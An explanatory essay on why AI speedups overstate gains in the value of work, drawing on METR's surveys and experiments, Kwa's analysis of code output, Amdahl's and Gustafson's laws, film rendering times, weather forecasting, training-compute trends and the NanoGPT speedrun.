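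A demand curve shows how many times a person would do a task depending on how many hours it takes. Suppose a dashboard takes a researcher 30 hours to build by hand and 1 hour with an agent. The first dashboard is worth 3 hours of the researcher's time, the second 2.5, the third 2 and the fourth 1.5, and any more would be worth less than an hour each.

When a dashboard takes 30 hours to build, the researcher builds none. Demand stays at zero until the build time falls to 3 hours and then rises quickly, so the demand curve is roughly L-shaped. When a dashboard takes 1 hour, the researcher builds four. Building them by hand would have taken 120 hours, so the apparent saving is 116 hours. But the four dashboards are worth only 9 hours of the researcher's time and took 4 to build, so the researcher gains 5 hours.

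On a graph, that gain of 5 hours is the area under the demand curve between the old and new time per dashboard. Counting the time saved on new tasks instead gives a rectangle of 116 hours, which is four dashboards multiplied by the 29 hours saved on each. Counting only old tasks gives zero, because the researcher used to build no dashboards. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that for a task like this, the new-task rectangle can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

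One Microsoft developer surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues had AI write a script, in an hour, that made tedious updates to web pages. Making the updates by hand would have taken 80 hours, and writing the script without AI would have taken about 30. The developer would never have spent the 80 hours and couldn't justify the 30 either, so the updates were worth less than 30 hours of work. The developer therefore gained at most 29 hours, and perhaps only a few, rather than the 79 that the comparison with manual work suggests.

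Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first attempt. Each app took minutes, when it would once have taken him months. But he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools made it easier, which suggests that he did not value the apps very highly.

People's past decisions not to do this work are good evidence against a huge gain from doing it now, but weak evidence that the gain is small. Someone who decides not to build an app that would take six months might still find it worth several weeks of work. Likewise, someone may skip a quite valuable task because learning the skill it requires would take far more effort than that one task is worth.

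Cadillac tasks can also distort estimates based on broad categories of work. METR discusses a 2025 calculation by Tamkin and McCrory, who concluded that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17 per cent. They found that people used Claude for about 11 per cent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made those tasks five times faster. They then multiplied 11 per cent by the natural logarithm of 5 to get roughly 17 per cent. This method is exact when the share of time people spend on each kind of task stays constant.

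METR thinks the 17 per cent is probably too high because people may change what they do within a category. A translator might still spend the same share of the week translating, but use Claude for short passages that nobody would have bothered to translate before. This change would not show up in the total time spent on translation. The fivefold speedup may be accurate for those passages but not for the contracts and reports the translator used to work on.

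### When the ordering fails

People don't always choose the most valuable work. METR points out that they decide how to spend their time based on how much faster they think AI makes them, and the developers in its early-2025 experiment badly misjudged this. METR researcher Kwa (2026) adds that people may write more code with AI because it is fun.

Suppose the engineer in METR's example enjoys using a new AI tool that doesn't save time. A pull request still takes five hours, so the uplifts on old and new tasks are both 1. But the engineer now spends 30 of the 40 hours on pull requests, and writes 10 documents and 6 pull requests. Their value is √60, or 7.7, which is 13 per cent less than before and below the limits set by the two uplifts.

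Learning can have a similar effect even when people choose sensibly. An engineer might spend a week making an agent do jobs that would be quicker by hand, to find out what it is good at. Output falls that week, but the engineer may be more productive for the rest of the year. The inequalities compare one period with another and leave out this investment.

Doing twice as much may also not be worth twice as much. If a researcher's second ten experiments are less useful than the first ten, value can rise by less than the uplift on old tasks. As an alternative to putting a number on value directly, Cunningham and Whitfill ask how much longer a person would need without AI to produce work as valuable as a given week's output with it. But to know how much extra value it is getting, an employer would still have to estimate how quickly returns diminish.

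The calculation also leaves out other people's time. If a designer spends an hour on a change worth two hours to the company, the designer seems to have gained an hour, but if an engineer then spends 90 minutes fixing it, the company has lost half an hour. The company that Ranganathan and Ye studied had many such changes, and review queues seem to have used up much of the gain from agents at established firms too. Employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study also worked through breaks, which raises output without raising value per hour.

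### Which tasks do experiments measure?

A randomised experiment doesn't rely on people's guesses about their speed, but it still measures speed only on particular tasks. In its follow-up to the early-2025 experiment, METR (2026) asked 57 open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on the rest. The ten developers who had taken part before finished 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4 per cent faster. Neither difference was statistically significant.

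Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers in METR's experiment said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to take part, or left out tasks after METR told them not to use AI. METR therefore thinks the real speedup is probably larger than the experiment shows.

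The developers in the experiment chose their tasks knowing that AI existed, but they left out many of the jobs with the largest speedups, so the tasks fairly represent neither their old work nor their new work. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of work to take advantage of agents, and that they produced more documentation or tests when they could use AI. A measured difference in time may therefore not match the difference in value.

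### Threefold speed, less than threefold value

METR tried to measure the gap between speed and value directly by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast at their current tasks. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

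People answered three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Answers to the first and third should be consistent, since someone who needs two months instead of one should produce half as much in a month. METR found a noticeable mismatch, which suggests that many people found value hard to estimate.

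Many people doing Cadillac tasks would produce this kind of gap between speed and value, though METR had expected a larger one. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would take 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the week's work would take 3.9 times as long without it, because the website alone would take 120 hours. But a small website may add very little to the academic's research.

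METR looked closely at the seven people who answered at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It examined public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Two others described agents doing things that METR's staff doubted they could do. A fifth person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this person had probably gained more in output than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

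The survey's sample is not representative, because METR found most participants through GitHub, universities, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing how badly earlier developers had judged their own speed may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. The comparison between speed and value is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions. However, the wording of the questions could have caused part of the difference.

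### Estimating speed from transcripts

Uplift on new tasks can also be estimated from records of the work instead of people's guesses. METR did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

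By this measure, AI sped up people's work by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The person with the largest gain, almost 12 times on the central estimate, averaged more than two main agents running at once and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day. In his most extreme session, measured at 196 times, he typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job the model estimated would take 13 hours by hand.

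METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. One person reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have been done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. For example, if 47 per cent of the work behind a sixfold speedup were worth nothing, the rest would amount to a speedup of about 3.2 times. The extra work is presumably worth something, so the gain in value from using Claude Code would probably be between 3.2 and 6 times.

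The transcripts also leave out the time when people do not use Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and spends another four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5 on new tasks. METR checked 34 of the model's time estimates against estimates by its staff and found that the model's were typically within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low.

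Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each pull request by 41 core contributors would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did an estimated 24 hours' worth of such work or more on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. No engineer could have done that much by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI clearly helped. But Epoch AI treats the time saved as an upper limit, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

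### What is eight times as much code worth?

The same reasoning applies to counts of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used this to estimate how much more value a researcher there produces. That differs from how much faster the company makes progress, which also depends on compute.

Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI speeds up only coding. In his simplest model, they still spend half their time coding with AI. The value of their work rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code makes their work about 2.8 (√8) times as valuable. Under the same assumptions, the uplift is about 1.8 on old tasks and 4.5 on new tasks.

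Researchers may have changed how much of their time they spend coding. Kwa found that this makes surprisingly little difference to the result:

| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding is a poor substitute for other research work, people spend less time on it when it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they must have become more than 20 times as fast at coding, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If coding is a good substitute, people spend more time on it, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code. The two effects almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold, but they would not for every increase.

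The estimate is more sensitive to what the new code contains. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although that figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code had lengthened as much, the real increase would be 4.4 times, and the gain in value would be about 1.8 to 2.1 times.

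Some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, including building a tool to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. He argues that even this code has a minimum value. If someone willingly spends an hour with AI on something that would take 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least an hour of their time, or 4 per cent of the time needed to do it by hand. This again assumes that people spend their time sensibly.

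Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher's work about 2.5 times as valuable. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before, which in Kwa's simplest model would make a researcher's work only about 1.6 times as valuable.

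## Why might faster tools lead to larger computations instead of earlier answers?

People who get a faster computer often give it a larger job instead of finishing the old one sooner. They tend to do this when a larger job gives a better answer and a deadline, a budget or their own patience limits how long it can run. Computer scientists described this choice precisely in an argument about parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors.

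### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967) argued that adding processors would help less than enthusiasts hoped, because part of any program is serial, meaning its steps have to run one after another. Amdahl reported that "housekeeping", such as managing data, had for ten years made up about 40 per cent of the instructions computers carried out, and he thought it was probably serial. A specialised system might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even then, housekeeping alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors handled the rest.

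Amdahl gave no formula, but other computer scientists turned his argument into one:

fixed-size speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

Here N is the number of processors and s is the serial share of the running time on one processor. If s is 10 per cent, ten processors do the job 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times as fast as one. No number of processors could make it more than ten times as fast. By the same law, the earlier software project became only about 1.4 times as fast when coding became four times as fast.

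Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that hardly anyone outside academic research runs the same job on larger and larger machines. At Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, scientists simulated physical processes by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. Given a more powerful machine, they could choose a finer grid or more steps, so that the job still took about as long as they were willing to wait. Gustafson assumed that the parallel part of the work grows in proportion to the number of processors while the serial part stays the same. Then

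fixed-time speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N,

where s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. With an s′ of 10 per cent and ten processors, the result is 0.1 + 9 = 9.1.

The two answers differ because the 10 per cent refers to different jobs:

| | Amdahl's job | Gustafson's job |
|---|---|---|
| Serial part | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Parallel part on one processor | 9 hours | 90 hours |
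| Total on one processor | 10 hours | 91 hours |
| Total on ten processors | 1.9 hours | 10 hours |
| Speedup | 5.3 | 9.1 |

In Gustafson's job, the serial hour is 10 per cent of the running time on ten processors but only 1.1 per cent on one. Putting 1.1 per cent into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 9.1, the same as Gustafson's formula. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, proved that the formulas always agree when the shares are converted this way, and criticised Gustafson for treating his results as an exception to Amdahl's law. Amdahl and Gustafson differ instead on which job people will choose to run.

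The same two formulas give two of METR's measures of uplift. For METR's engineer, who always spent half the week on pull requests, Amdahl's formula gives the uplift on old tasks (1.67) and Gustafson's the uplift on new tasks (3). The value of the engineer's work rose less than threefold. A fixed-time speedup can likewise overstate how much a scientist gains, because the larger job may not be worth all the extra computation.

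### What Sandia's 1,024 processors achieved

Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021 for calculating the stress in a beam, 1,020 for waves passing around obstacles and 1,016 for an unstable fluid, all on a machine with 1,024 processors. A longer paper, Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, gives slightly different figures for the enlarged jobs and adds results for jobs of fixed size:

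| Problem | Fixed-size speedup | Speedup on enlarged job |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | 637 | 1,020 |
| Fluid | 519 | 1,009 |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 |

At its original size, the beam calculation took 4.5 hours on one processor and 32 seconds on all of them. For the enlarged job, Gustafson and colleagues gave each processor as much of the beam as it could hold, which raised the number of pieces in the simulation from about 2,000 to two million. They estimated that one processor with enough memory would have needed about 20 years for that job.

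But the enlarged beam job would have taken longer than the original, needing more than a week to reach an answer even on 1,024 processors. Gustafson and colleagues had kept the amount of data per processor constant, but a finer grid also requires more rounds of calculation.

Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, warned that a machine that can do a thousand times as much work can't necessarily solve a problem a thousand times as large. For the beam, doubling the number of pieces along each side creates four times as many pieces and roughly doubles the number of rounds, so the work grows eightfold. In the original 4.5 hours, a machine 1,000 times faster could therefore solve a grid only about ten times finer in each direction, with about 200,000 pieces instead of two million.

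These experiments showed that a parallel machine could handle enlarged jobs efficiently, but they did not measure how often scientists enlarged their jobs or how long they let those jobs run. Gustafson relied on his knowledge of how people used computers for that, so his claim needs testing against records of actual use.

### Do richer films take longer to render?

When an animation studio renders a frame, a computer calculates the finished image from a description of the scene's objects, surfaces and lights. Blinn's law, named after the computer graphics pioneer Jim Blinn, holds that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant". According to the textbook Physically Based Rendering, a studio must finish a certain number of frames by a deadline with a certain amount of computing power. Artists want better images than these limits allow, so they use faster machines to render richer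 scenes.

Two Pixar engineers, Kanyuk and Emms (2012), in *Taming Render Times at Pixar*, agreed that the studio's images took as long as ever to render, and said artists spent every minute saved on more detail. The published figures for Pixar's films fit this only loosely:

| Film | Hours per frame | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Story* (1995) | 7 | 300 |
| *Cars* (2006) | 15 | 3,000 |
| *Cars 2* (2011) | 11.5 | 12,500 |
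| *Monsters University* (2013) | 29 | 24,000 |

The *Toy Story* figure comes from a press release by Sun Microsystems, which supplied the computers. The release, reposted to a mailing list by amp (1995) in *toy story*, gives 800,000 computer hours for 114,000 frames, or about 7 hours per frame. *Real-Time Raytracing*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, instead gives 2 hours per frame for *Toy Story* and 15 for *Cars*, while TechRadar's *25 years of magic* gives up to 30 hours for *Toy Story*. The figures for *Cars 2* come from Gizmodo's *12,500 CPU Cores Were Required to Render Cars 2*, and those for *Monsters University* from Computer Graphics World's *Back to School*. Fortune (2015) gives about 3,000 processors for *Cars* and about 20,000, not 24,000, for *Monsters University*.

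The figures for *Monsters University* are hard to reconcile. Pixar's supervising technical director on the film calculated that it took 100 million processor hours, which is roughly 670 hours for each of its about 150,000 frames, not 29. Perhaps many processors worked on each frame at once, or the total included test images and discarded versions. Hours per frame may therefore mean different things for different films, so the apparent fourfold rise since *Toy Story* is unreliable.

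The time needed for a whole film seems to have changed less. If the 800,000 hours for *Toy Story* were processor hours, they would have kept its 300 processors busy for about 111 days. The 100 million hours for *Monsters University* would have kept 24,000 processors busy for about 174 days. Processor hours rose 125-fold even though each processor was much faster, but Pixar also had 80 times as many processors. This comparison is rough, partly because, according to the Sun release, one processor would have needed 43 years, which is less than half of 800,000 hours.

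DreamWorks, another animation studio, reported totals for a series of similar films, which are easier to compare. According to Studio Daily's *DreamWorks Charges Into the Next Dimension* (2008), DreamWorks staff joked about "Shrek's Law", which held that each sequel took twice as many processor hours as the last. *Shrek* took 5 million hours, *Shrek 2* took 10 million and *Shrek the Third* took 20 million. The fourth film, in 2010, took more than 46 million, according to Computer Graphics World's *HP Technology Helps DreamWorks Animation Bring Shrek Forever After in 3D*. By 2016 a DreamWorks film took about 75 million, the studio's head of technology told PC Pro's *The Tech Of Shrek*. Growth had slowed, though the 2016 figure is for a typical film rather than another *Shrek*.

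These totals go beyond Blinn's law because processor hours per film rose many times over. They would have stayed level if the studios had only used up the gain from faster processors. The rise is a Jevons paradox in processor time, though faster processors were not the only cause, because successful studios also had more money to spend on computers.

The extra computation went into richer scenes. The *Computer Graphics World* article *Toy Story* counts 366 objects in the first *Toy Story*, 1,200 models in the second and 3,000 in the third. The character Sulley had 2.3 million hairs in *Monsters, Inc.* (2001) and 5.5 million in *Monsters University*. For *Cars*, Pixar wanted realistic reflections and shadows in scenes with as many as 75,000 cars. *Ray Tracing for the Movie 'Cars'*, by Christensen, Fong and colleagues, describes a method that rendered a test scene in 106 minutes instead of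 almost 16 hours, which made these effects practical for the film.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have a stricter deadline than film studios, because a forecast is useless once the weather it predicts has passed. A faster computer lets them divide the atmosphere into a finer grid and still publish on time. They can also run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. If most of the runs produce a storm, forecasters can be more confident that one will come.

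The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services, has both added runs to its forecasts and refined their grids. It began issuing forecasts based on multiple runs in 1992, with 33 runs, and increased the number to 51 in 1996. In 2016 it refined the grid of its main global forecast from about 16 kilometres to 9, and in 2023 it refined the grid of the multiple-run forecasts from 18 kilometres to 9.

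Halving a weather model's grid spacing creates four times as many columns of air to simulate. The model usually needs shorter time steps too, as Sandia's wave simulation did. If the steps also halve, each run needs eight times as much computation. A computer eight times as fast would then deliver the finer forecast at the same time of day as the old computer delivered the coarser one.

ECMWF's record clearly shows that forecasters have run larger jobs. It is weaker evidence that running time stayed constant, since grid sizes and numbers of runs don't show how long the jobs took. Forecasters could have used part of the gain in speed to publish earlier.

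### What determines the running time?

A forecast deadline fixes the running time. A budget can have a similar effect, because a studio that has already paid for its computers has to fit the film to them. Pixar invested so much in the 24,000 processors for *Monsters University* that its staff had to keep to targets for rendering time. They counted the hairs on characters and looked for ways to get the same appearance with fewer.

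Pixar's *Coco* also shows that studios have to work to keep rendering time down. In Foundry's *One billion assets*, Pixar staff recall that frames showing the film's elaborate towers at first took 1,000 hours each. They cut this to 55 hours by fixing faults and calculating some of the lighting in advance. Without that work, the scenes the artists wanted would have required far more computing than the studio had.

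Without a deadline or a fixed budget, the running time depends on how much people value a better answer and how much they mind waiting. Suppose a scientist would pay £100 for each doubling of a computation and £20 to avoid each hour of waiting. Extending a run from four hours to eight costs £80 in waiting, so it is worthwhile. Extending it from eight hours to 16 costs £160, so the scientist stops at eight.

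Now suppose the computer becomes twice as fast. The scientist still gains £100 by extending the run from four hours to eight, and still loses by extending it to 16. So the run takes eight hours again, but does twice as much computation. This is Gustafson's fixed-time case, and it corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

The result depends on how much each further doubling of the job is worth. If better answers become less valuable and the next doubling is worth only £60, the scientist will not wait another four hours for it, and will run the old job in half the time. If each further doubling is worth £200, the scientist will double the job twice and let it run for 16 hours, because the second doubling costs £160 in waiting. A faster computer can therefore shorten a run, leave its length unchanged or make it longer.

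Coding tools can also lead to larger computations, even though they don't make processors faster. Suppose a researcher has ten days to produce a result, and used to spend five writing the program and five running it. If a coding agent cuts the writing to one day, the program can run for nine days and do 80 per cent more computation by the same deadline. The researcher could instead run the old computation and finish four days early.

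### When do people take the gain as speed?

People usually want a faster answer when the size of the job is already settled. An engineer checking whether a beam will hold a given load gains little from a finer grid once the answer is clearly yes. A programmer looking for a bug wants to reproduce the failure as soon as possible, and a larger test only delays that. Someone with a small job may also have no useful way to enlarge it.

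Final frames for *Toy Story* took hours, but animators wanted fast tests. According to the Sun release, Pixar's software could produce test frames in as little as a few seconds because fast responses were important. Pixar thus used faster tools to get both quicker tests and more detailed final frames.

The effect also depends on the size of the speedup. In *The Workflow Scale*, Enderton and Wexler argue that artists soon use up modest speedups by making more complex scenes, as Blinn's law predicts. A larger speedup can change how an artist works. When an image takes an hour to render, the artist has to do something else while waiting, but when it takes a second, the artist can adjust a light and see the result immediately.

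Pixar's newest software has produced both faster results and larger scenes. VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) reports that the software rendered full frames about nine times faster in interactive work, where artists make changes and wait for the result. *Toy Story 5* also included scenes with 50 Buzz Lightyears and 50 toy horses, and the first shots to contain all 100 crashed the software and the computers.

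Even in interactive work, faster tools may not get the film finished sooner. An artist who used to try three versions of the lighting in an afternoon may now try 20 and still stop at the end of the day. Each test is a fixed-size job that finishes earlier, but the artist works for a fixed time and so does more computation in total.

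## Have machine learning experiments grown as the tools improved?

The largest machine learning runs now use about a billion times as much computation as those of 2012. Most of that growth came from companies buying more chips, and little came directly from better tools. Individual research papers don't seem to report more results than they used to, but people have reached fixed goals much sooner, most clearly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible.

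### What the tools made easier

Training a model requires derivatives, which measure how the model's error would change if each of its numbers changed slightly. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand and write code for them, then repeat the work whenever they changed the model's design. Automatic differentiation software removed this work by calculating the derivatives from the code that describes the model.

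Theano, from the Université de Montréal, brought automatic differentiation to many machine learning researchers around 2010, and Google released TensorFlow in 2015. Both originally made programmers describe the whole calculation before running any of it, so mistakes were hard to trace. PyTorch, which Facebook released soon afterwards, runs each step as the program reaches it, so researchers can look for mistakes as they would in any other program.

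Shared model libraries, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, let researchers download a published model instead of rebuilding it from a paper. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the settings and results of every run, which researchers used to copy into spreadsheets or lose. Automated parameter search launches runs and compares the results to find good settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the model during training. Without it, a researcher changes a setting, waits for the run to finish and tries again.

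Like coding agents, these tools mainly save labour and add no chips, though some also make the calculation itself more efficient.

### Bigger runs of about the same length

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from the University of Toronto, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train in 2012. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of five times a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

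Companies increased the computation in leading training runs by using more chips, using faster chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in computation.

For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts the increase in run length at 1.4 times a year. Its list of individual models suggests that most of this increase came before 2023. The table compares five of the models on Epoch AI's list:

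| Model | Developer | Year | Computation (Gopher = 1) | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 1 | 38 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 4 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 33 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 60 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 556 | 90 |

The list gives run lengths for six models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and all six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used almost 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but trained for slightly less time. At Grok 3's rate of computation, GPT-4's training would have taken less than six days. This pattern is very close to a pure fixed-time speedup, although six models is a small sample and the list has no run length for Grok 4.

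A company could train a model for longer than three months, but at some point it would do better to wait before starting. A rival that starts later can use newer chips and better methods, and may overtake a run already under way. Epoch AI calculates that, for this reason, training for longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, with a plausible range of six to 14 months. The six largest runs with known lengths were much shorter than nine months.

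### Money, chips and predictable returns

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, while compute has grown fivefold. The difference implies that computation has become about 1.4 times cheaper each year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. With constant spending, that rate would increase training compute about eightfold in six years, compared with more than 15,000-fold at five times a year.

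Company accounts show the same surge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that money presumably pays for running models for customers, so the increase overstates the growth in research spending.

Companies were willing to spend so much partly because larger runs had reliably produced better models. A developer can train several small models, see how quickly errors fall as the runs get larger, and estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying for it. Few kinds of research offer such a predictable return, since a researcher with an untested idea usually can't say how much better the result will be for ten times the money.

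Tools made the growth possible more than they caused it. A run on tens of thousands of chips needs software that divides the model among them and recovers when some fail, and without it the extra money would have bought very little. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to the whole period from 2010, which includes the arrival of TensorFlow, PyTorch and coding agents. The models are scattered widely around that trend, so a modest effect from any one tool could go unnoticed.

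The size of the largest training runs is also a poor measure of how many experiments researchers do. The final run for a model like GPT-4 comes after many smaller ones that researchers use to choose the design, data and settings. The final run could grow a thousandfold while the number of smaller runs stayed the same.

### How many runs go into a paper?

The best figures on ordinary research papers are several years old. In January 2020, Varoquaux, in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, summarised answers that he and Xavier Bouthillier had collected from authors at two leading conferences. Between a third and a half replied. Most of those who ran experiments tuned their model's settings, typically three to five of them, using fewer than 50 training runs. They compared their method with about four others (baselines), which they usually tuned too.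 They typically reported four results per model on each task to show how much the outcome varied.

Almost half of the authors who tuned their settings did so by hand. Most of the rest used grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Trying three values for each of four settings takes 81 runs (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), well above the usual number. Better methods existed, but most researchers were missing out on them, according to *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon*, a post by Mila, a Canadian research institute that built a tool for such methods with IBM.

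Varoquaux thought the most likely reason for so few runs was the cost of computation. Suppose a paper compares a new method with four baselines, tunes each of the five with 50 runs, and then runs each four more times for the published results. That makes 270 runs for one task. If each run takes two hours on the researcher's only chip, the chip will be busy for more than three weeks. Software that launches the runs automatically saves the researcher a lot of tedious work but doesn't reduce the computing time.

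The survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether experiments were growing. It does show that most researchers did not do large numbers of runs, even though tools had made extra runs almost effortless.

### Tables, figures and papers

In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026), Brand analysed about 70,000 papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. He found no rise in the number of figures, tables or formal results, such as theorems, per paper. The share of papers that linked to a code or data repository did increase, but no faster after ChatGPT's release than before.

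These counts are only loosely related to machine learning experiments. Brand's sample included papers on artificial intelligence and statistical machine learning, alongside mathematics, economics and the natural sciences, but it left out arXiv's main category for machine learning. A table can also summarise four runs or 400. Conferences limit paper length, so authors who run more experiments may fit them into the same number of tables or leave most of them out.

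Brand also counted papers per author. Among people who posted at least one paper in a year, the average rose smoothly, with no jump after late 2022. Authors who had posted before 2020 put their names on noticeably more papers in recent years, but the rise disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, because teams had become larger. New authors, who might have been the keenest users of AI, showed no real change.

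The number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category more than quadrupled in a few years, while growth in the other large categories sped up only slightly, if at all. Researchers moving into a fashionable subject could account for much of the increase in artificial intelligence papers. By Brand's count, more than 40 per cent of recent computer science papers in his sample mentioned large language models or something closely related.

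An increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean an increase in experiments, because AI can write a paper's text as well as its code, and a researcher can split one set of experiments into three thin papers.

### Which figures reflect better tools?

Pressure from reviewers could also increase the number of experiments. In the late 2010s, several studies found that new methods often did no better than old ones once researchers tuned the old ones with equal care. These results gave reviewers good reason to ask for more baselines, better tuning and repeated runs.

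The effect of reviewers' demands is hard to separate from the effect of better tools, because what a reviewer can reasonably ask for depends on how much work it takes. Few reviewers will insist on a comparison that would take a month to program, but they can routinely expect one if a shared library already includes the method. In that case, the tools have raised the standard for publication, and authors have to run the extra experiments whether or not those experiments answer a question they care about.

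Of the figures here, the number of runs in a parameter search reflects the effect of tools most directly, because automated search removes the labour of each extra run and little else. Training compute and run length mostly reflect budgets and chips. The number of experiments each researcher runs, tracked over many years, would be the most useful figure. OpenAI has some data of this kind for its own staff, but it can't be worked out from the conference survey or the counts of papers.

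### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the speedrun, nobody can use a better method to justify a larger model. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires every contestant to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same training text. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They must also repeat their runs enough times to show that they didn't just get lucky. They can change almost anything else, and the fastest time wins.

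The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By March 2026, after 77 records, contestants had cut it to about 86 seconds. They later reached 79.7 seconds, and in June 2026 an AI system built by Recursive reached 77.5, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. That is about 35 times as fast as the original.

A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, sorted the first 77 records by whether the main idea was taken directly from existing work, adapted from it or new. Ideas taken directly made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and new ones 1.6 times, and multiplying these together gives roughly the total speedup. Much of the contestants' progress therefore came from research that other people had done for other purposes. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

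A few records came directly from better tools. Upgrading to a new version of PyTorch cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Another record cut it from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature that lets the model skip some of its comparisons between words. In both cases, the contestants reached the same goal sooner by adopting work that other programmers had already done.

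These tools sped up the training run itself, whereas coding agents mainly speed up writing its code. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimated the number of operations in each record and found that most of the records also reduced the computation needed for training. The three-minute version, for example, learned from about a fourteenth as much text as the original.

### The work behind each record

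The run became 35 times shorter, but improvements did not become quicker to find. METR (2026) estimated the human effort by interviewing two of the most successful contestants and having an AI model judge the work behind every record. Since early 2025, each 1 per cent gain had taken about 16 hours of work. At that rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours.

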